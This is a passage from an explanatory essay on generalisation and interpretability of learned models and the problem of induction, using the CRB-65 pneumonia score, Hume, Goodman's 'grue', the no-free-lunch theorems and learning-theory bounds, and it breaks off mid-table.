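# Generalisation, Interpretability and the Problem of Induction in Learned Models

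## What it means for a model to generalise and to be interpretable

A learned model is a rule for making predictions that has been fitted to data. Lenders use such models to estimate who will repay a loan, and doctors to estimate which patients are in danger. Generalisation is how well a model predicts cases not used to fit it. Interpretability is how well a suitably trained person can understand how it works. Both bear on the problem of induction, the philosophical question of what justifies drawing conclusions about unobserved cases from observed ones. Computer scientists, statisticians and philosophers disagree about whether the two properties go together, and about whether anyone can vouch for a model's predictions without understanding the model. Some of the disagreement is verbal, since "generalises", "interpretable" and "complex" each have several meanings in the literature.

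### A risk score and a neural network

The CRB-65 score, which doctors can use to judge the severity of pneumonia, counts as a small learned model because researchers derived it from the records of earlier patients. A patient gets one point for each of four findings: mental confusion, a breathing rate of at least 30 a minute, low blood pressure (systolic below 90 or diastolic no higher than 60 mm Hg), and an age of 65 or more. *New perspectives on community-acquired pneumonia in 388 406 patients* reports that in German hospitals in 2005 and 2006, 2.40% of patients with no points died in hospital, compared with 13.43% of those with one or two points and 34.39% of those who had three or four points or needed mechanical ventilation at admission.

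A neural network could also be fitted to the same records. It takes in every measurement the hospital has on file, passes the numbers through several layers of weighted sums, each followed by a simple non-linear step, and outputs a probability of death. It may have a hundred thousand weights. An automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts each weight to bring the outputs closer to the recorded outcomes.

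The records that go into the fitting are the training data. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, lay out the usual way of making talk of new cases exact. Statisticians assume that the training cases and all new cases come independently from one fixed but unknown source. Independence means that drawing one patient does not alter the chances for the next, which an outbreak on a single ward would violate. Given the assumption, every model h has a true risk, the probability that it errs on a new case from that source:

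L(h) = P[h(X) ≠ Y]

Here X stands for a patient's findings, Y for what happens to the patient, and h(X) for the prediction. We can't calculate this number directly because we don't know the source, but we can calculate the training error, which is the share of training cases the model gets wrong. The generalisation gap is the difference between the two. The problem of induction enters with the one-source assumption, which Sterkenburg and his co-authors call a substantial claim about the uniformity of nature.

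A model with a small gap can still predict badly. Across the German records, 14.10% of patients died, so the rule "every patient survives" is wrong about 14.10% of them and will be wrong about roughly the same share of new patients from the same source. Its gap is close to zero, but it is useless. If the network erred on 2% of its training cases and 9% of new ones, its gap would be seven percentage points, yet its predictions would be better. Accuracy on new cases is what matters to a patient. Authors differ over which of these quantities "generalise" describes. Sterkenburg and colleagues say that a model generalises well when its gap is small, while the philosopher Tim Räz, in work discussed below, says it does so when it is accurate on cases outside the training data.

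Researchers estimate the true risk with a held-out test, in which they set some records aside, fit the model on the rest, and count its errors on the held-out records. With 2,000 held-out patients and an observed error rate of 9%, the usual 95% margin of error is about plus or minus 1.3 percentage points, provided that the patients come independently from one source.

A model's true risk depends on the source of the cases it is used on. New cases from the same source as the training data are in-distribution, cases from a different source are out-of-distribution, and the change of source is called a distribution shift. *Severity Assessment of Lower Respiratory Tract Infection in Malawi* (Birkhamshaw, Waitt and colleagues, 2013) reports how CRB-65 performed after a large shift, when it was used to score 240 patients admitted to a hospital in Blantyre over two months in 2010. The main measure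 was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher score than a randomly chosen survivor, counting ties as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. CRB-65 reached 0.649, and a threshold of two points identified only 36.4% of the patients who died.

Differences between the patients probably explain much of this result. Earlier researchers had derived and validated the score on large groups in industrialised countries. In Blantyre the median age was 37 and only a tenth of the patients were over 65, so the age point seldom applied. Only 12 patients were confused. Of the patients with a known HIV status, 79.9% were positive. The score treats older age as a risk, but 8% of the patients over 55 died, against 18.3% of the whole group.

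The same study shows why a held-out test matters. It searched 43 variables for those associated with death, combined five of them into a new score, and reported an AUC of 0.867 on the same patients used to select the five. Only 44 of those patients had died, about one death for each candidate variable, so some of the fit is probably due to chance. Comparing 0.867 with 0.649 means comparing one score's performance on its own training data with another's performance out-of-distribution.

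Some shifts are smaller. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Pneumonia*, a 2026 review, lists a neural network for chest X-rays developed on data from 7,105 patients. It outperformed CURB-65, a five-variable score related to CRB-65, on 947 later patients, but its predicted probabilities matched actual death rates poorly in two external groups. Using a model can also cause a shift. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2018) retells a case in which a model gave pneumonia patients with asthma a lower risk of death, presumably because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. If doctors had used the model to decide whom to treat first, those patients might have lost the care that had lowered their risk.

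### Four meanings of "interpretable"

A model is interpretable if a suitably trained person can follow how it works, and opaque otherwise. This definition leaves open what "follow" involves. Lipton found that many researchers called their models interpretable without saying what they meant, and he distinguished several ideas that the term had been used for.

The strictest standard is simulatability, which requires that a person can take the inputs and the parameters and work through every step to the prediction in a reasonable time. A nurse can do this with CRB-65 at the bedside, but nobody can do it with a hundred thousand weights. Even a large model, however, can take little work for a single prediction. A decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, can fill many pages while any one patient passes through only a short branch. "Reasonable" is vague, but people's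 capacity for attention varies only so much, so Lipton concludes that a long enough rule list, a deep enough tree or a linear model with enough variables can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

Decomposability requires that each input, parameter and calculation have an intuitive meaning, as the point for confusion does. A parameter's meaning can be easy to put into words and still depend on what else is in the model. Lipton notes that in a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the other inputs include old age, infancy or immune deficiency.

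Algorithmic transparency concerns the learning procedure. For a linear model, one can prove that training ends at a unique solution, but deep networks have no such guarantee in advance. A linear model with 50,000 anonymous inputs would be algorithmically transparent but neither simulatable nor decomposable.

A post hoc explanation leaves the model unchanged and supplies an account afterwards. It may be a sentence in words, a list of similar past patients, or a saliency map, which marks the parts of an image that most affect the output. It requires no loss of predictive accuracy, but it may mislead. Moving a single pixel can produce a very different saliency map, and if developers tune a system to satisfy its readers, its explanations may be plausible but wrong. Lipton remarks that people also explain their own decisions afterwards, possibly by a different process from the one they used to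 decide. A post hoc explanation that describes how the model reached its output is an interpretation in the strict sense, meaning a claim about the model that can be true or false.

Lipton uses these distinctions to reject the common view that linear models are simply more interpretable than deep networks. Linear models are more algorithmically transparent, but they often need heavily processed inputs to match a network's accuracy, and they lose their decomposability as a result. He cites his own work with colleagues on clinical records as an example.

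### Why even simple models differ

Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, started with models that statisticians commonly regard as interpretable and asked what makes them so. He considered only the function that a trained model computes, not whether that function accurately represents the world.

A linear model has the form

f(X) = β + w₁X₁ + … + wₙXₙ

A reader can understand a linear model through its form. Each input makes its own contribution, the contributions add up, and a given change in an input has the same effect everywhere, so a reader who knows how the model behaves at one point knows how it behaves at all of them. A decision tree divides the possible inputs into regions and assigns one prediction to each. The prediction in one region is no guide to the next, so the reader has to start from the whole division and work down. Räz looked for a mathematical property that would explain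 why both are interpretable and did not find one, since small trees are in general neither linear nor continuous nor monotone. The only functions that belong to both families are constant ones, such as "every patient survives", which he calls maximally interpretable.

CRB-65 adds up points like a linear model, but each point comes from a cut-off, as in a tree. Räz also examines generalised additive models, which replace each weighted input with a curve and add up the curves, so a reader can plot and inspect each curve separately.

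Interpretability is also a matter of degree. A tree that may grow without limit can fit any finite set of records perfectly, but by then it is no longer readable. Räz names four factors: the number of inputs, the size of the model, how far the effect of a single input departs from a straight line, and how intricately the inputs interact. These do not combine into a single scale. A small tree, for example, contains interactions among several inputs but is still easy to read, because the interactions are only a sequence of yes-or-no decisions. Lipton suspected that the term "interpretability" might be ill-defined. Räz answers with a comparison to mathematical proof. Different theorems need different methods, yet it is usually clear whether a given proof works. Similarly, one can say exactly what a reader understands about a given linear model or tree. His answer is convincing for such models,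 but it leaves the matter open for deep networks, which he places at the unreadable end of all four dimensions.

*From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (Räz, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of question, why a model gave one patient a high risk and why deep networks as a class predict new cases well. An answer to the second would be a theory of learning, perhaps a statistical one. Someone could have such a theory and still be unable to follow any particular network, or could follow a particular network without having the theory.

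### Three kinds of complexity, and difficulty

The common description of networks as complex and scores as simple is ambiguous, because "complexity" can refer to at least three quantities, none of which measures how hard a model is to understand.

The number of parameters is the easiest to count. Capacity is a property of a model class, the set of all models that a learning method could return, and it measures how flexibly the class can fit arbitrary labels. The standard measure of capacity for yes-or-no predictions is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of cases that models in the class can label in every possible way. For straight lines dividing a plane it is three, because a line can separate three well-placed points in every way but cannot do this for any four points. Capacity matters because theorems connect it to the generalisation gap. Description length is the number of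 symbols needed to write a model down. It depends on the chosen language, and Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that if one encoding makes a model short, there is always another that makes it long.

Models compared in ordinary research can have the same number of parameters but different capacities. *Theory as data compression* (2026) compares expected utility, the standard economic theory of choice under risk, with a rival that has the same number of parameters but is far more flexible. The widely used selection criteria AIC and BIC penalise only the number of parameters, so they selected the rival even when expected utility had generated the data.

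One construction separates all three quantities. *Real numbers, data science and chaos* (Boué, 2019) gives a short formula with a single parameter that reproduces any dataset to any desired precision. The method is easiest to see in his simpler first version, which joins the binary digits of all the values into one number. In two binary digits, the values 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 are 01, 10 and 11, which join to make the binary number 0.011011. Its first two digits give the first value. Multiplying by four and dropping the whole part moves the digits two places to the left, so that 10 now leads and gives the second value. Repeating this step gives the third. For 1,000 values at eight binary digits each, the parameter needs about 2,400 decimal digits. The formula has one parameter and can fit any dataset, but its full description is as long as the data. The digits carry no information about what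 comes after the last stored value, so Boué expects no generalisation from the formula and shows none.

Yet a reader who has followed the example knows what the parameter contains, how it got there and how the formula reads it out, even if the arithmetic is too long to do by hand. Parameter count can also mislead in the other direction, since a linear model with 300 familiar inputs is easier to understand than a network with 300 weights. Capacity does not measure readability either, because it is a property of a class of models, while a person reads a single model. A tree with three splits is readable even when it comes from the class of all trees, which can fit any finite dataset. Conversely, a class containing only two enormous networks, both fixed in advance, has almost no capacity, but neither network is readable. Description length is also a poor guide, since a telephone directory is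 very long but anyone can use it, whereas the output of a few lines of code that repeat a chaotic calculation may be impossible to predict.

### Three claims about separation

The claim that generalisation and interpretability are separate can mean three things. The first is that they are separable in meaning, so that either can occur without the other. Single examples are enough to support this. The rule "every patient survives" is as readable as a model can be but predicts no deaths, and Boué's formula is well understood but does not generalise. An opaque network with a good record on new patients generalises without being interpretable. The claim is less secure if understanding means using the model to understand the disease. A model that is false to the world then gives no understanding, and accuracy becomes part of what interpretability means. Räz keeps the two properties separate by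 setting accuracy aside at the outset.

Generalisation and interpretability may vary independently among the models people actually build. But they could also be correlated, as height and weight are, despite differing in meaning. Caruana, Koch and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, write that the more accurate kinds of model are usually not intelligible and that intelligible ones are often significantly less accurate. If so, the two properties are distinct but negatively correlated. Someone who believes that simple rules are likelier to be true would expect a positive correlation instead. Only comparisons of many models can settle the question, and the result may differ between in-distribution and out-of-distribution cases.

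Or generalisation and interpretability may be separable in evidence, so that one can judge how well a model generalises without interpreting it. Scoring a model on held-out cases takes only its predictions and the true outcomes. But the result applies only to the source of those cases, and a hospital in a new country has no outcomes yet. A doctor in Blantyre who read the four lines of CRB-65 could have foreseen that the age point would rarely apply to patients with a median age of 37, but only a count of deaths could show that older patients there died less often.

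The claim about fact depends on the claim about meaning, because properties that could not occur apart could not vary independently. Apart from this dependence, a person can accept one claim and reject another. If readable models predicted better on average, the claim about fact would be false, but a tester could still measure their advantage without reading any of them. Even if readable models predicted no better on average than opaque ones, reading a particular model might reveal a fault that no available test cases would expose.

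## Why past fit cannot guarantee the next prediction

Doctors who use CRB-65 and hospitals that use a neural network both rely on earlier patients as a guide to later ones. Philosophers asked what justifies this long before anyone fitted a model by computer, and their arguments apply to both methods.

### Hume's circle

The classic argument comes from the philosopher David Hume, in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* (1748). In one of his examples, people have found that bread nourishes them, and they expect the next loaf to do the same. Hume accepts this expectation, but he asks what reasoning leads from "bread has nourished us so far" to the different claim that "bread that looks like this will nourish us".

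A proof of the kind used in geometry cannot show that the future will resemble the past. Denying a proven conclusion is a contradiction, and there is no contradiction in supposing that nature changes its course. For example, something could fall from the clouds that was like snow in every way except that it tasted of salt. Experience cannot show that the future will resemble the past either, because every argument from experience already relies on that assumption, and using one to support it would be circular. The past's record as a good guide is also only a fact about the past, so appealing to it relies on the same assumption.

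A larger held-out test can't guarantee the next prediction either, because its margin of error is valid only if future cases come from the same source as the test cases. It also doesn't help to say that experience has taught us about a hidden mechanism, such as the inner powers by which bread nourishes. Hume calls this the same difficulty in different terms, since those powers might change while the bread looked the same.

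Hume did not conclude that people should stop making predictions. He wrote, "As an agent, I am quite satisfied in the point," but as a philosopher he wanted to know the foundation of such predictions. His argument doesn't show that the next prediction will fail, or even that it probably will.

### Goodman's invented colour

The claim that the future will resemble the past does not specify in what respect. In 1954 the American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed how much this matters by inventing the colour word "grue". An object is grue if someone examines it before a chosen future date, say 1 January 2030, and it is green, or if nobody examines it before that date and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is therefore both green and grue. The generalisations "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit all the observations equally well, but the first implies that emeralds first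 examined in 2030 will be green, and the second that they will be blue.

Goodman argued that "grue" can't be dismissed as contrived just because its definition mentions a date. He introduced a companion word, "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before 2030 and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green": a thing is green if it is grue and examined before 2030, or bleen and not examined before then. Goodman's own solution was to prefer the words that people have projected more often in the past, which again relies on a past record.

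A grue-like counterpart to CRB-65 gives the same score as CRB-65 to everyone admitted before 2030, and four minus that score to everyone admitted from 2030 on. The two agree on every patient in the German records, so although no hospital would use the counterpart, the reason for rejecting it must come from outside those records.

Muhlstein (2020), in *The Relativity of Induction*, constructs such rivals by joining any finite string of observations to any continuation that a computer program could generate. The resulting hypothesis fits every observation so far and predicts the chosen continuation. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, conclude from Goodman's puzzle that even someone certain that induction works would not yet know which inductions to make.

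### The argument applied to learned models

Put together, these points make an argument about every learned model:

1. Any finite set of records fits many rules, and those rules disagree about cases outside the records.
2. The records give no reason to prefer one of these rules to another, because all of them fit.
3. Anyone who prefers one therefore relies on a further assumption, and the evidence for that assumption also lies in the past.
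4. None of this depends on how complex a rule is or on whether anyone can understand it.

If all four are true, past fit does not guarantee any model's next prediction, whether the model is a four-point score or a network with a hundred thousand weights.

Suppose a hospital records three findings as present or absent: confusion, fast breathing and low blood pressure. This gives eight kinds of patient. Suppose also, unrealistically, that the findings settle the outcome, so that patients of the same kind either all survive or all die. The hospital has seen five kinds. Patients with no findings, with only fast breathing, or with only low blood pressure survived. Patients with only confusion, or with confusion and low blood pressure but not fast breathing, died.

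Three kinds of patient remain unseen, and each may survive or die, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to complete the records. Two models fit the five known kinds perfectly. One is a one-line rule that patients die if and only if they are confused. The other is a lookup table that lists the five known outcomes and fills in the rest by coin toss. The rule predicts survival, death and death for the unseen kinds, in the order of the columns below, while the lookup table predicts death, survival and death.

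| Fast breathing and low pressure | Confusion and fast breathing | All three findings | One-line rule: correct out of 3 | Lookup table: correct out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| survive | survive | survive | 1 | 1 |
| survive | survive | die | 2 | 2 |
| survive | die | survive | 2 | 0 |
| survive | die | die | 3 | 1 |
| die | survive | survive | 0 | 2 |
| die | survive | die | 1 | 3 |
| die | die | survive | 1 | 1 |
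| die | die | die | 2 | 2 |

Each model's scores add up to 12 over the eight completions, an average of 1.5 correct out of three, which is the same as guessing. Every other model has the same average, because any prediction about an unseen kind is right in four of the eight completions. This can happen without distribution shift, since the three unseen kinds may come from the same source as the five known ones and may not have come up at the hospital yet.

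More records would narrow the field without changing the problem. If the hospital saw a sixth kind, four completions would remain, and then two. A held-out test works in the same way: it eliminates the rules that fail on the held-out cases, but leaves rules that agree on all of those and disagree elsewhere. Probability theory gives the same answer. If two rules each fit the data with certainty, then

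P(rule 1 | data) / P(rule 2 | data) = P(rule 1) / P(rule 2)

Whatever odds a person gave the two rules beforehand are still the odds afterwards.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

In the 1990s the computer scientists David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved general versions of this result, the no-free-lunch theorems. Let A be any learning method for yes-or-no outcomes, S its training data and D a possible source of cases. If we average over all possible sources with equal weight, then

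E[L(A(S)) on cases outside S] = 1/2

for every method A. The error in this formula is not the true risk, because it leaves out cases that already appear in the training data. If the eight kinds of patient were equally common, the average true risk of either model would be 1.5/8, or about 19%, since both are right about the five known kinds. The distinction matters less for records with hundreds of measurements, where a new patient seldom matches an old one exactly, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that in practice the two quantities often nearly coincide.

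Wolpert took the theorems to mean that all learning methods are equivalent on average. His favourite illustration compares cross-validation with anti-cross-validation. In cross-validation, a standard procedure, researchers fit several candidate methods on part of the data and keep the one that makes the fewest errors on the rest. Anti-cross-validation keeps the one that makes the most. On Wolpert's view, neither has a formal justification that the other lacks. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) describes the original theorems as, loosely speaking, a formal version of worries about induction that go back to Hume. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that they correspond more exactly to the half of Hume's argument that concerns proof. They show that mathematics alone cannot establish that a method will do well. Hume needed a separate argument, about circularity,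 to address whether experience could establish it.

The claim of equivalence depends on the equal weights. In the example, a patient with all three findings dies in four of the eight completions. Now suppose the hospital admits its first patient with confusion and fast breathing, and the patient dies, as the one-line rule predicted. Four completions remain, and a patient with all three findings dies in two of them, so the chance is still one half. Under equal weights, no observation changes the chances for an unseen case, so someone who adopts them has assumed from the start that learning is impossible. Sterkenburg and Grünwald credit this criticism to a 1995 paper by Rao and colleagues. They also cite the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, who points out that equal weights on infinite sequences amount to certainty that no computer program could generate the observed sequence.

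Wolpert replied that anyone who prefers unequal weights must justify them, and that for any two methods, as many weightings favour one as favour the other. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this count repeats the same averaging, now over the weightings themselves, and that the burden of proof falls on whoever claims the methods are equivalent. They also doubt that assigning objective probabilities to possible worlds makes sense at all. They are right about equivalence, and Wolpert himself now says that nobody should read the related theorems for optimisation problems as advocating equal weights. But his demand for a justification of unequal weights repeats Hume's question, and criticising equal weights doesn't answer it.

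A weaker result, which doesn't rely on averaging, is that every method that learns only from data does badly on some possible source where another method does well. Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, traces one version to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Given any machine that predicts the next digit in a string of zeros and ones, we can build a string by always writing the digit the machine did not predict. The machine is then wrong at every step. But the string follows a definite rule, so a second machine given that rule predicts every digit correctly.

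Belot also shows that any method fails on vastly more infinite strings than it succeeds on. A method succeeds on a string if it eventually stops making mistakes. After its last mistake, the string continues as the method predicts, so the method and the finite part up to that point determine the rest. There are only as many finite strings as whole numbers, and infinitely more infinite strings, so any method fails on almost all infinite strings. Belot proves a subtler version for strings that a program can generate, so the difficulty isn't confined to patternless strings. The result doesn't establish how often anyone encounters the strings on which a given method fails.

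### Justification relative to a model class

Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept the version of the result that does not use averaging, but they reject the view that learning methods take only data as input. Many standard methods also take a model class, and the user's assumptions go into choosing it. Empirical risk minimisation, perhaps the most standard method, returns whichever rule in the class makes the fewest errors on the training data.

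Suppose the hospital considers only rules that use at most one finding. There are eight: predict death if a given finding is present (three rules), predict death if it is absent (three), always predict death, and always predict survival. Only the confusion rule fits all five records. So when the class of rules is restricted, only one rule in it may fit a finite set of data, and the first premise of the argument then fails. But the fit is unique only because of the restriction, since rules outside the class fit the same five records equally well.

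What users get in return for choosing a class is a guarantee. If the cases come independently from one source, the rule that this method returns has, on average, a true risk no more than

√( ln|F| / 2n )

above that of the best rule in the class, where |F| is the number of rules and n the number of training cases. For eight rules and 2,000 patients this comes to 2.3 percentage points, and for a million rules to 5.9. The opposite method, which returns the rule with the most training errors, comes equally close to the worst rule in the class. There is a similar guarantee for a simple form of cross-validation. A hospital that uses half of its 2,000 records to fit a hundred candidate methods and the other half to choose between them can expect to end up within 4.8 points of the best candidate. Anti-cross-validation would lead it towards the worst. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that it is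 a mistake to call the members of these pairs equally justified.

None of this conflicts with the no-free-lunch theorems, because the best rule in a class may still be a poor one. In the completion where the confusion rule is wrong about all three unseen kinds, its true risk is 37.5% if the eight kinds are equally common. The guarantee still holds because no other rule in the class does better. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) makes the general point that a method can be justified relative to its model class, although no class has an absolute justification.

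Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that deep learning fits their account less neatly. It is hard to separate a network's model class from the learning method, which makes it hard to say which assumption needs defending.

### Local facts instead of a uniform nature

Hume looked for a single principle behind every induction, the uniformity of nature. The philosopher Elliott Sober argues that this involves a logical mistake. Every induction needs some assumption, but it doesn't follow that they all need the same one, just as everybody has a mother but not the same mother.

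John Norton similarly holds, in the material theory of induction he set out in 2003, that facts about the subject matter license inductions and no universal rule does. A chemist who has melted a few samples of bismuth may conclude that all bismuth melts at the same temperature, because samples of an element share such properties. An inference of the same form about wax is a bad one, because "wax" covers many different mixtures. On Norton's view, facts about bodies, such as what low blood pressure does to someone with an infection, support the use of CRB-65 in another hospital, and no principle about nature as a whole is needed.

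However, the facts themselves came from earlier inductions. Chemists learned that elements are uniform by examining samples, and that inference relied on other facts, and so on, so Hume's circle has become a regress. Samir Okasha thinks this is less worrying than one enormous untestable assumption, while Sterkenburg and Grünwald think it leaves the sceptical problem unsolved. Muhlstein traces the same regress through engineering practice. An engineer who uses a straight-line classifier suspects from earlier experience of similar problems that a straight line will roughly separate the cases.

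Some assumptions may be inborn. *Machine Learning, Statistical Inference and Induction* (1999), an online notebook, suggests that natural selection has restricted the hypotheses that people and animals consider. If so, those restrictions were also shaped by success in past environments. According to *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026), even a formal procedure for checking assumptions rests on higher-level assumptions.

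Norton's theory therefore does not refute the third premise, but it does let a critic test specific claims. Nobody knows how to test whether nature is uniform, but a hospital can check whether its older patients are at greater risk, as older patients are in Germany. The deaths in Blantyre counted against that claim.

### Following the best method so far

Schurz tries to show that a certain way of using induction is optimal, meaning that in the long run it does at least as well as any available alternative. He doesn't try to show that induction is reliable. In *Human Induction in Machine Learning*, Spelda and Stritecky explain how the optimality argument works for learned models.

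Suppose m methods make predictions round after round, and everyone learns the outcome after each one. The methods can be anything: regression models, networks, a fortune-teller. Schurz's strategy, meta-induction, keeps a running total of each method's successes and predicts a weighted average of what the methods predict. The weight of a method grows exponentially with its total, so the better performers soon dominate. After n rounds, the strategy's success rate falls short of the best method's by at most

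1.78 × √( ln m / n )

With ten methods, the shortfall is at most 8.5 percentage points after 1,000 rounds and 0.9 points after 100,000. The proof requires the measure of error to be convex but assumes nothing about the source of the cases, so the bound holds even if the source changes at any time.

Because the bound is a mathematical result, Schurz avoids Hume's circle. He then notes that ordinary inductive methods have so far predicted better than fortune-telling, so a person who follows the strategy will now rely on them. But the strategy can be optimal without being reliable. In a world without patterns, it would do no better than guessing, and in the long run neither would anything else. The bound also covers only average success over many rounds, not the prediction for the next patient.

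The strategy also has a practical limit in hospitals. It needs several methods running side by side and an outcome after every round, so a hospital that installs one fixed model and never follows up its patients has no totals to update. Spelda and Stritecky accept that the justification has to change where people cannot check outcomes, as when researchers use a model to reconstruct the distant past.

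### Whether learning theory has solved the problem

Some people who know the mathematics think the problem of induction is nearly solved. They point to guarantees like the one for empirical risk minimisation, and to Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every hypothesis a computer program could generate. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) presents Solomonoff induction as evidence that general learning is possible. On this account, the method needs to assume only that the environment has some structure, without specifying which.

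The guarantees depend on the one-source assumption. A hospital can check whether last year's patients fit it, but concluding that next year's will too requires induction. Using learning theory to support the assumption is therefore circular, as Spelda and Stritecky explain. Some theorems need only a weaker assumption, that the order of the cases makes no difference, but that is also a claim about cases nobody has seen.

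Solomonoff induction has a different weakness, which is that its starting weights depend on the choice of programming language. It gives each hypothesis a weight that shrinks with the length of the shortest program for it, and discards hypotheses when they conflict with the data. Like any description length, this length varies with the language. Defenders point out that changing the language alters every length by no more than a fixed amount, which enough data will outweigh. But Muhlstein proves that for any finite body of data, and any finite set of hypotheses that fit it, one can put those hypotheses in any order by choosing a suitable language. If "grue" and "bleen" were among a language's basic instructions, the program for "all emeralds are grue" would be shorter than the one for "all emeralds are green". Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses, therefore needs its own defence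 before it can be used to choose between hypotheses that fit the data.

Learning theory gives an exact account of which methods will do well if an assumption holds and how many cases they need. It does not justify the assumption itself, which is what Hume questioned.

### Always in question, but not equally

The fourth premise, that complexity and interpretability play no part in the argument, holds. Someone who can read the one-line rule knows what it predicts for a patient with all three findings, but not whether that patient will die. They can also see that the rule assumes only confusion matters, and a doctor may have an opinion about that. The lookup table is just as easy to read, but its last three entries came from coin tosses, so they involve no assumption that a doctor could assess.

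Goodman's puzzle rules out only a theory that predicts without assumptions which patterns a network will learn. Engineers could still have a theory that works under stated assumptions, as the guarantee for empirical risk minimisation does. HLRS's *The strangest error*, a blog post from a computing centre in Stuttgart, discusses the odd patterns that networks learn and people would never use. It concludes too much when it argues that, if the puzzle has no solution, no theory can predict which of these patterns a network will learn.

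Hume's argument and the theorem without averaging show that any model might fail on its next case. But we could conclude that all models are equally likely to fail only if we gave every possible completion of the records equal weight, and with those weights nobody could learn anything.

Suppose that doctors have reasons, from physiology or from other hospitals, to give a weight of one half to the completion in which confusion alone decides who dies, and that they divide the other half equally among the remaining seven. Under those weights, the one-line rule should be right on average for about 2.1 of the three unseen kinds, and the lookup table for about 1.3. There is still an even chance that the rule is wrong about at least one kind. If the doctors had equally good reasons to favour the completion that matches the lookup table instead, the two scores would be swapped. The rule's advantage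 comes from the doctors' reasons, and being short and easy to read adds nothing unless someone can show that short or readable rules are more often right.

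## Whether simplicity makes generalisation more likely

A common argument for readable models is that they are simple, and that simple models are more likely to be right about new cases. The first claim is doubtful, because parameter count, capacity and description length do not measure how hard a model is to read. Theorems support the second claim for new cases from the same distribution as the training data, but they depend on how many rules the learning method could choose from, not on how simple the chosen rule is.

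### A guarantee for a class fixed in advance

Suppose a hospital writes down a class H of candidate rules before it looks at any records, and then counts each rule's errors on m training cases. For any one of these rules, the chance that its training error differs from its true risk by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2mε²), because chance errors average out over many independent cases. The chance that at least one of |H| rules is off by more than ε is at most |H| times as large. Setting this total equal to δ and solving for ε gives a standard result. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in the class has a training error within

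√( ln(2|H|/δ) / 2m )

of its true risk.

With 10,000 patients and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 0.023 for 1,000 rules and 0.187 for 2^1000 rules, a number with 302 digits. The margin grows slowly because the formula uses only the logarithm of the number of rules. However, a network with 100,000 weights, each stored in 32 bits, has 2^3,200,000 possible settings, which gives a margin of 10.5. The gap can never be larger than 1, so the guarantee rules nothing out.

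The formula does not depend on what the rules look like. It gives the same margin, 0.023, for a thousand scoring rules like CRB-65 as for a thousand lookup tables filled in by coin toss, as long as the hospital chose them before seeing the data. The tables would predict badly, but the hospital would see this from their training errors, which would be close to one half.

Readability can still help indirectly, because there are few short descriptions. At most 2^1001 rules fit into 1,000 binary digits, or about 125 characters of text, so a hospital that considers only such rules has a margin of about 0.187. A full page of instructions, say 3,000 characters, may be just as easy to follow, but the class of rules that fit on a page has a margin of 0.91. Sterkenburg and colleagues quote the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who said in 1978 that the simplicity of the individual rules is "only incidental"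 in arguments of this kind.

The words "in advance" matter a great deal because the bound has to count every score the search could have returned, however short and readable the final one is. The researchers in Blantyre could have chosen the five variables of their new pneumonia score from the 43 candidates in 962,598 ways. Even if they had settled every other detail of the score beforehand, the margin for 240 patients would be 0.19, which is more than the share of those patients who died.

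### Capacity and the fundamental theorem

Infinitely many straight lines can divide a plane, so counting rules doesn't work for that class. But many of these lines label the training cases identically, and only the different labellings matter. There are 1,024 ways to assign two labels to ten points, but straight lines produce only 92 of them if no three points lie on one line. For a hundred such points, they produce 9,902 out of about 10^30. The VC dimension, which is three for lines, is the largest number of points for which a class can produce every labelling. Beyond it, the number of labellings the class can produce grows like a power of the number of points, while the number of possible labellings doubles with each new point.

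The fundamental theorem of statistical learning, which goes back to Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis in 1971, makes this exact for yes-or-no predictions. A class of rules has a finite VC dimension if and only if it has uniform convergence. This means that for any margin and confidence level, some number of training cases is enough, whatever their source, to bring the training errors of all the rules within that margin of their true risks. The number required grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension, so a class with lower capacity has a stronger guarantee.

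Under the theorem, a class with infinite capacity has no guarantee that covers every possible source, but it may still predict well on the actual source. The guarantee also describes the situation before anyone draws the sample. The 2026 part of *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, which deals with regularisation, warns that a hospital can't move directly from "training errors will probably be close to true risks" to "this rule, which has a low training error, probably has a low true risk". The second statement is about one rule and one sample, and it needs a further argument.

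A class with low capacity may contain no good rule. Vapnik's method of structural risk minimisation deals with this by arranging several classes in order of capacity and adding each class's margin to the training errors of its rules. Suppose the best of 1,000 rules errs on 12% of 10,000 training cases and the best of 2^1000 rules errs on 5%. With the margins added, and δ split between the two classes, the totals are 14.4% and 23.7%, so the method selects the rule from the smaller class even though it fits the data less well. Giving up some fit for simplicity in this way is called regularisation.

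*Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* argues that this procedure justifies a preference for simplicity without assuming that the truth is simple, because anyone who wants the guarantee has to make the trade, whatever the world is like. The argument works, but it justifies less than people usually want from Occam's razor. The rule with 5% training error may still be the better one, even though the hospital has a weaker guarantee for it. The hospital also decides which rules go into the small class, and the mathematics doesn't require them to be rules a doctor would call simple.

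### One parameter and any labels

A class can look very simple and still have unlimited capacity. Take all rules of the form

sign(sin αx)

where x is a single measurement and α is the only parameter. A rule in this class labels x with a plus if the sine wave is above zero at x and with a minus if it is below. Now take the points 0.1 and 0.01. There are four ways to label them, and some value of α produces each.

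| Label wanted at 0.1 | Label wanted at 0.01 | α | αx at 0.1 | αx at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | π | 0.1π | 0.01π |
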